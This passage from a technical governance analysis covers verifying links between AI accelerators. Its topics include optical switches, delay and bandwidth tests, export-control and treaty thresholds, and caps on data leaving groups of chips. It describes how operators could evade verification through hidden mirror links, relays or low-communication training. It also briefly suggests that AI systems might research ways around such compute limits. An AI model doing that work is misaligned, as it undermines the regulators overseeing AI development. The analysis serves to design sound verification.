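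Optical NVLink is due to return with the next generation, Rubin Ultra. In *Nvidia*, an analysis of the company's March 2026 announcements, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) describe the NVL576, which joins eight 72-GPU racks. Copper connects the GPUs to switches in their own rack, and co-packaged optics on the switches connect the racks. Patel, Xie and Nishball expect NVIDIA to make only a few NVL576s, for testing. The Decoder reports that NVIDIA has built a working prototype, Polyphe, from older GB200 hardware. In November 2026, *Towards Scale-Up Networking* still listed the NVL576 as announced.

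The following generation, Feynman, is due in 2028, according to Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman*. It includes the NVL1152, which joins eight racks of 144 GPUs each. NVIDIA's technical blog describes optical links between racks, but NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts the system would be "all CPO" (co-packaged optics). Patel and colleagues expect copper to remain inside each rack, though they warn the plan could easily change. If they are right, a working NVLink port on a GPU will still be weak evidence that a switch is nearby, but it won't be evidence that the other GPU is nearby.

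The table compares the systems, with a dash where the sources above give no figure. The TPU 8i bandwidth comes from SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, and the CloudMatrix384 bandwidth comes from BestHub's *Inside Huawei's CloudMatrix384*.

| System | Extent | Where the fibre is | Bandwidth per accelerator | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 | 4,096 chips, 64 racks | Between racks, through mirrors | – | About 5 ns per metre of fibre, plus conversion |
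| Google TPU 8i | Up to 1,152 chips | Between groups of 32, through mirrors | 2,400 GB/s | At most seven hops |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 chips, 16 racks | Throughout, with electronic switches | Over 392 GB/s each way | Under 1 µs extra between nodes |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 chips | Between racks | About 1,950 GB/s | – |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs, one rack | None for NVLink | 1,500 GB/s each way (1,800 GB/s at launch, before NVIDIA's October 2026 revision) | – |
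| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra NVL576 (announced) | 576 GPUs, eight racks | Between racks | – | – |

### Three hard cases

Suppose that accelerators A and B are honest and have the answer circuits needed for a precise delay test. B takes 150 to 160 nanoseconds to answer, and signals take 5 nanoseconds per metre in copper or fibre. If the link is optical, converting the signal at both ends adds 100 nanoseconds in each direction. The link runs at the speed of encrypted NVLink 5, about 673 GB/s. The operator might connect A and B in any of these ways:

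| Connection | Round trip in the delay test | Time for a 9 GB transfer | Direct link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres of copper | 170–180 ns | 13.4 ms | Yes |
| 100 metres of unbroken fibre | 1,350–1,360 ns | 13.4 ms | Yes |
| 100 metres of fibre with a mirror switch in the middle | A few nanoseconds more | 13.4 ms | Only if the operator has declared the switch and its setting |

The copper link is easier to prove than an optical one. It passes a delay test with a 180-nanosecond limit and a bandwidth test with a 15-millisecond limit.

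The long fibre passes the same bandwidth test, because it adds only about 1.2 microseconds to a 13.4-millisecond transfer. It fails the delay test by a wide margin, but it is still a direct link because the definition allows any length of cable. The optical modules count as signal repeaters. Some add their own error-correction bits, but the module at the far end removes them, so the pair delivers the same bits it received.

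The verifier must therefore either raise the delay limit to about 1,360 nanoseconds or reject a link that contains only cable and repeaters. A length of 100 metres is not extreme, since Urata and colleagues report links of up to several hundred metres in Google's data centres.

The mirror is harder to classify because it acts like a connector between two fibres while it stays still, but like an NVLink switch, it has a setting that determines which device is at the other end. The operator should therefore have to declare it as a switch. However, the definition also requires a switch to belong to the same fabric by sharing the links' protocol, and a mirror has no protocol. A workable rule would count a mirror switch as part of a fabric only if all the fibres plugged into it belong to that fabric. If some of them led to an outside network, one command could connect a scale-up port to that network.

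Both tests give almost the same result with the mirror as without it. If the operator turns the mirror to a third accelerator, C, a new handshake will reveal C's identity, but the earlier results for B will not show the change.

A cheating operator would lose very little time by turning the mirror back and forth. Commercial mirror switches take 10 to 20 milliseconds to make a new connection. A PCIe link needs about 9 milliseconds to start up, and if a scale-up link is similar, A could change partners in about 30 milliseconds. Sending one full set of gradients for Llama 3.1 over a single NVLink 5 link takes 16 seconds, so switching to a hidden partner and back would add less than half a per cent to that time. Google's normal procedure for rearranging a slice is much slower, at ten seconds according to Lockwood, but an operator who wanted to cheat could write a faster one.

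If A works as intended and logs interruptions, it would record each loss of light. The operator would therefore have to alter A or steal its key to keep the hidden link secret.

Mirrors also make it easier to break a limit on cluster size. An operator could declare the 64 racks of a TPU v4 pod as 64 separate clusters, then join them after an inspection by moving the mirrors. An inspector who traced every fibre would find the same wiring before and after. Jouppi and colleagues describe the isolation between slices as "air gapped". That is fair for customers who share a pod, because they can't move the mirrors, but a regulator is concerned about the operator, who can move them.

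### A delay limit as a choice about distance

With copper, the verifier can base its delay limit on the longest cable that would work and reject anything slower. Fibre works over such long distances that someone has to decide what length to permit.

If the rule permits L metres of fibre, the limit has to cover B's slowest answer, the two conversions and the journey in both directions:

limit = 160 + 200 + 10 × L nanoseconds

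Now suppose that the operator declares L metres but uses only 2 metres and inserts a relay. In B's fastest time, the honest parts of the path take 150 + 200 + 20 = 370 nanoseconds. The relay can use the rest:

time for the relay = 10 × L − 10 nanoseconds

| Fibre permitted | Delay limit | Time for a relay | What could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 380 ns | 10 ns | A simple device that copies bits without decoding them |
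| 10 m | 460 ns | 90 ns | A relay that decodes 5,440-bit blocks |
| 100 m | 1,360 ns | 990 ns | An undeclared electronic switch |
| 500 m | 5,360 ns | 4,990 ns | Possibly the fastest paths through network cards |

A's timer measures only the total delay, so even more precise timing could not distinguish 500 nanoseconds in a relay from 500 nanoseconds in 100 metres of glass. Any relay can pass if it adds less delay than the permitted fibre and has enough capacity for the bandwidth test.

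The limit also allows a greater distance than its name suggests. An operator could place B 150 metres away by replacing the 100 metres of permitted fibre with a laser beam through air.

A verifier could recover some precision by setting a separate limit for each link, based on the length of its fibre. If a fibre had been measured at 40 metres, the test would only have to allow for timing errors on that link. But the verifier can't rely on the operator to report the length, because the operator could declare 100 metres, install 10 and use the 900 nanoseconds saved for a relay. An inspector would have to measure the fibre, perhaps while recording its fingerprint, and measure it again after any repair that changed its length.

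A regulator who only wants to know which site B is at could permit 500 metres of fibre. To exclude every undeclared device, the regulator would need either the measured fibre lengths or a ban on long fibres. A ban would rule out ordinary designs such as Google's, whose optical links are longer than a rack because they join racks.

### Can a mirror switch attest to its setting?

The mirrors can't sign anything because they hold no key, and they can't read a nonce that passes through them because they never turn the light into bits. A and B can run any handshake, and the mirrors will affect it no more than the fibre does.

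The equipment that controls the mirrors could sign a record of which ports are connected. In Palomar, a processor running Linux receives the commands to connect ports, and high-voltage circuits tilt the mirrors. Cameras image the mirrors using a separate infrared beam, and software uses the images to correct the mirrors' aim. A manufacturer could add a root of trust to the processor and have it sign its firmware, the current connections, the mirror positions that the cameras detect, and a log of every change.

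This record would cover the time between tests. If A and B pass tests on Monday and Friday, and the log shows that their mirrors did not move in between, the operator could have diverted the link only by other means, such as moving a fibre by hand or building a second switch into the path. The verifier could also compare the log with A's record of interruptions. If A lost its signal when the log shows no mirror movement, someone may have disturbed the fibre.

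Even if nobody had stolen the switch's key, the record would have serious gaps. It would show that port 17 connects to port 84, but not which accelerator is at the end of either fibre. The verifier would need a map of the wiring, from an inspector or from handshakes between the chips. The signed data would also have to include the switch's calibration table. Urata and colleagues explain that each Palomar switch stores the mirror voltages for all 18,496 possible connections. If an operator altered that table, the switch might report port 84 while aiming the light at port 85.

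The verifier could check the record by choosing the mirror settings itself. It would send the switch a random arrangement, have every accelerator run a handshake with whatever device it was now connected to, and compare the results with the wiring map. A false record or a mislabelled port would probably produce some unexpected neighbours. But the check would interrupt the job and would miss a relay outside the switch that forwarded everything unchanged.

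A slower switch would make some of this cheating impractical. Urata and colleagues compare mirror-based switches with robotic patch panels, which move the fibre connections mechanically. A robot makes one connection at a time, taking minutes for each, but the connections stay in place without power. Each of the 48 switches in a TPU v4 pod makes 64 connections, so a robot replacing one switch would need over an hour to rearrange its connections, even at one minute each. An operator who had diverted the whole pod could not restore it in time for a surprise test.

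But the operator would lose much of the benefit of optical switching. According to ServeTheHome, Google uses the mirrors in its TPU 8t pods to replace failed chips with spares before restarting the job from a saved copy. With a robot, each replacement would delay the restart by minutes.

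## Should a rule govern wiring or communication capability?

A rule about linked accelerators could govern wiring, meaning which chips a cable, circuit board or switch joins. Or it could govern effective communication capability, meaning how fast and with how much delay two chips can exchange data, whatever the path. The choice matters most for relays and fast networks, because two chips joined by a very fast relay don't have a direct link but may be able to train a model almost as well as two chips on the same NVLink switch.

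### Limits on a chip's ports

In October 2022, the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for chips that met both of two conditions. First, a chip's inputs and outputs together had to carry 600 GB/s or more to and from other chips, counting both directions and excluding ordinary memory. Second, its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second meets the second condition.

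The H100 met both conditions easily. Its NVLinks carry 900 GB/s, its PCIe port carries another 128 GB/s, and its processing score is about 16,000. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links for Chinese customers. The H800's eight NVLinks carry 400 GB/s, and its PCIe port brings the total to 528 GB/s. The H800 therefore needed no licence under this rule, although its processing score was more than three times the threshold.

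BIS applied the rule using the highest rate that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so nobody had to test a link. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the restricted rate, so NVIDIA could not have complied by disabling links in software if a buyer could re-enable them.

The main control applied only if both conditions held. In a lower tier, under anti-terrorism controls, fast ports alone were enough to trigger restrictions. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor* gives that lower tier's thresholds as 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s.

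The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped link speed from the main control in October 2023. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), cites public comments, recent technology and the earlier rule's effect on national security. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) adds that some chips outside the 2022 limits had proved nearly as capable of training AI models as the restricted ones, a description that fits the H800.

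The revised rule restricts a data-centre chip if its processing score is at least 4,800, or if the score is at least 1,600 and the "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A US official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the aim was to stop buyers from combining smaller chips to get similar performance.

The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 20. If a manufacturer divided the same design into eight equal chips, each would score about 2,000 with the same density, and the strictest tier of the rule would cover it. If the manufacturer divided it into 20, each would score about 800 and would not be covered. BIS was still concerned about buyers combining chips, but it no longer relied on slow links to prevent this. Its January 2026 rule on sales to China and Macau has no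 criterion for links either.

### Definitions of a cluster

Executive Order 14110 defined a computing cluster by the network between machines rather than the ports on a chip. A cluster meant machines in a single data centre, "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). The order applied this definition to foreign customers of US cloud companies, among others. Cloud companies would have had to report a customer's training run if it took more than 10^26 operations on such a cluster.

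"Transitively" means that if machine A is connected to B, and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster even if no cable joins A and C. This covers a ring of 10,000 chips, which a limit on each chip's neighbours would miss. The single-data-centre condition left a larger gap. An operator could split 120,000 H100s evenly between two data centres. Each half would reach only 6 × 10^19 operations per second, so neither would count, however fast the fibre between them.

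In September 2024, BIS proposed a reporting rule based on the order but with a higher network threshold of 300 Gbit/s (Mayer Brown, 2024). The wording quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* also leaves out the single-data-centre condition. Omitting it might have closed the gap, if fibre between two sites counted as "data center networking".

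The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would have required quarterly reports on current activity and on plans for the next six months. A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to confirm in seven quarterly reports that nothing had changed before it could stop reporting. It therefore could not have ended its reporting duty just by unplugging some cables. But the proposal depended on the executive order, which was revoked in January 2025.

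Both network thresholds are now too low to distinguish one AI data centre from another. A single Rubin GPU can have 1,600 Gbit/s of network-card capacity, so in practice only the number of operations per second would decide whether a modern cluster had to be reported.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets much lower thresholds. It would require monitoring of any "covered chip cluster" with more processing power than 16 H100s. The network threshold is 25 Gbit/s between chassis, the cases that hold servers. These thresholds are meant to leave ordinary people alone, since few individuals own 16 H100s and internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 Gbit/s. They are also meant to be low enough to make it hard to train one model across many unmonitored clusters.

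The table converts these thresholds to one-way rates and adds two proposals that limit what crosses the edge of a group.

| Rule or proposal | What it measures | Threshold | One-way rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rule, 2022 | All of one chip's ports, except to memory | 600 GB/s, both directions | 300 GB/s |
| US executive order, 2023 | The network between machines | 100 Gbit/s | 12.5 GB/s |
| US reporting proposal, 2024 | The network between machines | 300 Gbit/s | 37.5 GB/s |
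| Draft treaty, 2025 | The network between chassis | 25 Gbit/s | 3.1 GB/s |
| BIS request for technical proposals, 2023 | The edge of a group of up to 256 accelerators | 1 GB/s | 1 GB/s |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | The edge of a group of 128 H100s | 1 Mbit/s | 0.000125 GB/s |

### A cap at the edge of a group

Scher and Thiergart's cap is so low because serving a text model requires far less outside communication than training one. The chips within each group of 128 H100s keep their fast links, and only text has to enter or leave the group while it answers users. Training across several groups requires them to exchange gradients.

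Scher and Thiergart estimate the gap for Llama 3.1 405B. Sixteen GPUs can read about 5,000 tokens of input per second, so 128 can read about 40,000. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. The group therefore needs

40,000 × 17 / 8 = 85,000 bytes per second

or 85 KB/s. Exchanging gradients at every training step takes 131 GB/s, about 1.5 million times as much. Scher and Thiergart then assume that better training methods could reduce this traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 MB/s. Their cap of 1 Mbit/s, or 125 KB/s, is slightly above what serving needs and about a hundredth of what this more efficient training needs. Training would therefore take about 100 times as long.

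The gap is narrower if the operator divides the model by layers, an approach called pipeline parallelism. Each group then holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next group. In Llama 3.1 405B, the result for one token is 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, about 15,000 times the size of the 17-bit token.

Scher and Thiergart consider an operator who claims to serve models on 128 groups but secretly trains one model across all of them. They assume a model designed for this purpose, with only 5,000 numbers per token. The cap would allow 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the operator compressed the results 100-fold. Llama's developers trained it at about 2.6 million tokens per second, roughly 2,000 times the compressed rate.

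Inspectors could check the cap through visits and cameras, without seeing the model's code, weights or data. Operators could also add the networking equipment to existing chips, whereas the manufacturer has to build in a fixed set. However, a state leaving the agreement could remove the limits just as easily.

The cap would also restrict some permitted work. A model that produces images or video might need far more than 1 Mbit/s, and Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing some groups to do this work under closer supervision. The right group size also changes as developers find ways to serve more users with fewer chips.

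A more serious problem is training that depends mainly on generated text. Scher and Thiergart warn that future developers might spend most of their computation on producing synthetic data and relatively little on updating the model's weights. The cap wouldn't slow the production of synthetic data, because it permits text generation. At the generation speed they use for Llama, a group of 128 H100s would produce about 1.4 billion tokens in 48 hours and could send them all out under the cap.

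The groups would still need new weights as the model improved. But an operator could load them over the fast connection that Scher and Thiergart propose opening about every 48 hours, and then generate more training data for two days. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check which weights each group loads, which would make the scheme less private.

### Training with rare synchronisation

Ordinary training across several groups of chips averages their gradients at every step. DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, does so much less often:

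1. Each group starts with a copy of the same model.
2. It trains its copy on its own data for many steps without contacting the other groups.
3. It sends out the difference between its new weights and its starting weights.
4. A central server averages the differences, updates the shared model and sends it back to every group.

If each group trains for 100 steps between exchanges, the average traffic falls by a factor of 100. The groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the final model may be worse than one trained with the same amount of computation and an exchange after every step.

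The table gives the results that Scher and Thiergart collected in 2024. A dash means they do not give the figure.

| Method | Model size | Reduction in communication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 150 million parameters | One exchange per 500 steps | Similar to ordinary training |
| OpenDiLoCo | 1.1 billion | One exchange per 125 steps | Slightly worse for the same computation |
| OpenDiLoCo | 1.1 billion | One exchange per 500 steps | Worse than with 125 steps |
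| A similar method by Sani and colleagues | 7 billion | – | Worked, but without a comparison at equal computation |
| CocktailSGD | – | Gradients compressed 117-fold | No loss when fine-tuning an existing model |
| SWARM | 1 billion | Layers divided among machines with 500 Mbit/s connections | Good use of the GPUs |

Scher and Thiergart get their 10,000-fold reduction by multiplying a 100-fold reduction from less frequent exchanges by another 100-fold reduction from compression. They acknowledge that this is imprecise, partly because the compression result comes from fine-tuning. All the models in the table are also far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. But the results date from 2024 or earlier, so a regulator setting a limit today should treat them as the least that a determined operator could achieve.

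A strict limit would encourage developers to improve these methods. In an ordinary data centre, communication might take up 10% of training time, so eliminating it would save only that much. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap, communication would take up more than 99% of the time, so any reduction in it would shorten training almost in proportion. They also suggest that AI systems might do the research needed to get around such limits. In 2026, Ansari still listed distributed training among the main threats to rules based on computing power.

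### The same gradients over six connections

A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of gradients at two bytes each. Suppose two groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, each training step takes 10 seconds of computing, and the chips wait while the gradients cross the connection. The table shows how long 100 steps would take if the gradients are sent once per step at the full rate, leaving out the overhead of the collective operation that averages them.

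| Connection between the groups | Time for 140 GB | 100 steps, exchanging at every step | 100 steps, exchanging once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 GB/s (NVLink 5) | 0.16 seconds | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 100 GB/s (one 800 Gbit/s network card) | 1.4 seconds | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 100 Gbit/s | 11 seconds | 35 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 25 Gbit/s | 45 seconds | 1.5 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 35 minutes |
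| 1 Mbit/s | 13 days | 3.5 years | 13 days |

Replacing NVLink with a 100 Gbit/s network doubles the training time if the groups exchange gradients at every step, but adds only about 1% if they exchange once every 100 steps. The less frequent exchange cuts the average load from 14 GB/s to 0.14 GB/s, or about 1.1 Gbit/s. At that frequency, even a network limited to the draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s threshold would add less than 5% to the training time.

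Only the 1 Mbit/s cap slows this kind of training severely, and compressing the gradients weakens its effect. With 100-fold compression, each exchange takes 3.1 hours, so training with one exchange per 100 steps takes about 12 times as long as it would without the cap. That is much less than the 100-fold slowdown Scher and Thiergart intended, because this model is smaller than Llama 3.1 405B and each step takes longer. With one exchange per 500 steps, training would take only about three times as long, although the model might be worse. A regulator would therefore need a lower cap to stop the training of 70-billion-parameter models than to stop the training of larger ones.

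### The case for wiring

Wiring has the practical advantage that an inspector can trace a cable without knowing what the chips are computing, and a manufacturer can fix the number of working links before selling a chip. A rule about wiring also doesn't depend on estimating how much data the best training method needs. O'Gara and colleagues add that knowing which accelerators are connected helps a verifier check other claims, such as how many operations a training run used.

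One objection to a wiring rule is that wiring is a poor guide to what chips can do together. A Rubin GPU's network cards can be faster than a V100's scale-up links, so a rule that limited only scale-up links would restrict the older, slower connection but not the newer, faster one. Supporters of a wiring rule could reply that it should count network ports too. That would fix the problem, but the rule would then need a threshold to separate important ports from trivial ones, which would make it partly a rule about capability.

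Operators can also change the wiring after an inspection, especially if they use mirror switches. Permanently disabled ports, slower switches and signed logs of every connection would make such changes harder. These measures reduce operators' flexibility, but they don't depend on guesses about future training methods.

The strongest objection is that training with infrequent synchronisation needs no special wiring. An operator could divide 16,000 H100s into 1,000 groups of 16, the largest group the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, and join the groups by connections slower than 25 Gbit/s. At 40% of their maximum speed, the chips could perform 10^26 operations in about six months. This assumes that the groups lose no efficiency by working separately, which is optimistic for so many groups. Even so, a limit on linked chips doesn't by itself limit the size of a training run.

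Restricting high-bandwidth links to groups of 16 H100s limits the size of the model that each group can easily train. With a common training method, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes, including its gradient and optimizer state. A 70-billion-parameter model then needs 1,120 GB, which would barely fit in the group's 1,280 GB of memory. To train a much larger model, an operator would have to divide it between groups and send intermediate results over the slow connections, or repeatedly move data to and from ordinary server memory.

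The draft treaty counts chips by their processing power, which misses part of this effect. Its drafters acknowledge that memory matters for training but consider it less important than operations per second. Yet four Rubin GPUs have 1,152 GB of memory, nearly as much as 16 H100s. A rule meant to keep large models off small groups of chips should therefore also limit each group's total memory.

### The case for capability

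Training depends on how quickly data arrives, not on the type of cable. A capability rule would treat a fast relay, a bundle of network cards or a new kind of optical link the same as NVLink. Operators would gain nothing by relabelling equipment, and regulators wouldn't have to classify each new device as a switch, a repeater or something else.

The main difficulty is measurement, because an operator can delay data to make a fast path look slow. Although a timed transfer can show a cloud customer that a path is as fast as promised, it can't prove to a treaty inspector that a path is slow enough.

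A regulator can limit the equipment instead of measuring the path. If every route out of a group of chips passes through a device that physically can't exceed 1 Mbit/s, inspectors don't have to test the chips' top speed. But they do have to check the wiring to confirm that there are no other routes.

Another approach is to record how much data the chips send. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for NVLink and PCIe traffic, which a manufacturer could adapt for this purpose. They would show a large exchange of gradients even over a permitted connection. However, Ansari considers existing counters the weakest option against a cheating operator, because the manufacturer designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. The counters also can't distinguish gradients from other data, such as a model the operator is loading legitimately.

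Critics of capability rules can also point out that any threshold will become outdated. The US network threshold tripled between the 2023 order and the 2024 proposal, while training methods that need less communication lowered the useful limit. Scher and Thiergart accept that regulators would have to keep adjusting the cap, but think gradients will probably always need more capacity than text. They also expect that text could be compressed to less than one bit per token, which would let a regulator reduce the cap at least 17-fold without slowing text models.

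The two kinds of rule therefore work best together. A limit on the size of training runs should specify a capability, the maximum data rate into and out of each group of accelerators, because a list of forbidden cables would miss other fast paths. Inspectors should enforce that limit by checking cables and equipment, which is more reliable than measuring the top speed of a path whose owner wants it to seem slow. The rule would also need a separate limit on total computing power, since many small groups can still be used together over slow links.

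An exporter selling a fixed set of chips has a similar choice. The sale contract could limit how fast data can leave the set, while the manufacturer disables spare ports and restricts the others. For a cloud customer, the rule could be a promised speed and delay, and the customer would have little reason to object if the cloud provider achieved them with unusual wiring.

### Which link tests still matter

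Tests of direct links remain most useful for work that divides each layer of a model across several chips. Suppose a model has 80 layers and its chips combine their results twice per layer, or 160 times for each token it generates. The chips would wait about 0.2 milliseconds per token at the 1.2-microsecond round trip that Ma and colleagues measured over NVLink, and about 2.6 milliseconds at the 16 microseconds they measured over a network. An operator who replaced these links with a slow relay would therefore lose performance. A joint test of delay and bandwidth checks both properties the work needs.

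| Work divided between the chips | What the connection must provide | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of each layer | A high rate and a short delay | Joint delay and bandwidth test |
| Specialised sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model | A high rate and a short delay | Joint delay and bandwidth test |
| Copies of a model that exchange gradients at every step | A high rate | Timed bandwidth challenge |
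| Copies that exchange gradients once in 100 steps | About 1 Gbit/s in the 70-billion-parameter example | Inspection of every route out of the group, and a cap on its rate |
| Generating text for users or for later training | Enough capacity for text, plus an occasional fast transfer of weights | A cap on the rate, and checks on the weights that each group loads |

Delay hardly matters when accelerators exchange gradients at every step. A round trip through 10 kilometres of cable adds 100 microseconds, which is negligible beside a 10-second step. A regulator concerned about this kind of training should count a distant group with a high-bandwidth connection as part of the cluster, even if the group would fail a delay test.

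If two groups of chips exchange data only rarely, an ordinary internet connection may be fast enough for them to train one model together, so a failed bandwidth test between the groups doesn't rule out joint training. Tests inside each group can still confirm that the declared chips are present and connected as claimed. To find out whether the groups are training together, the verifier would have to monitor the data leaving each group and account for what its chips compute.
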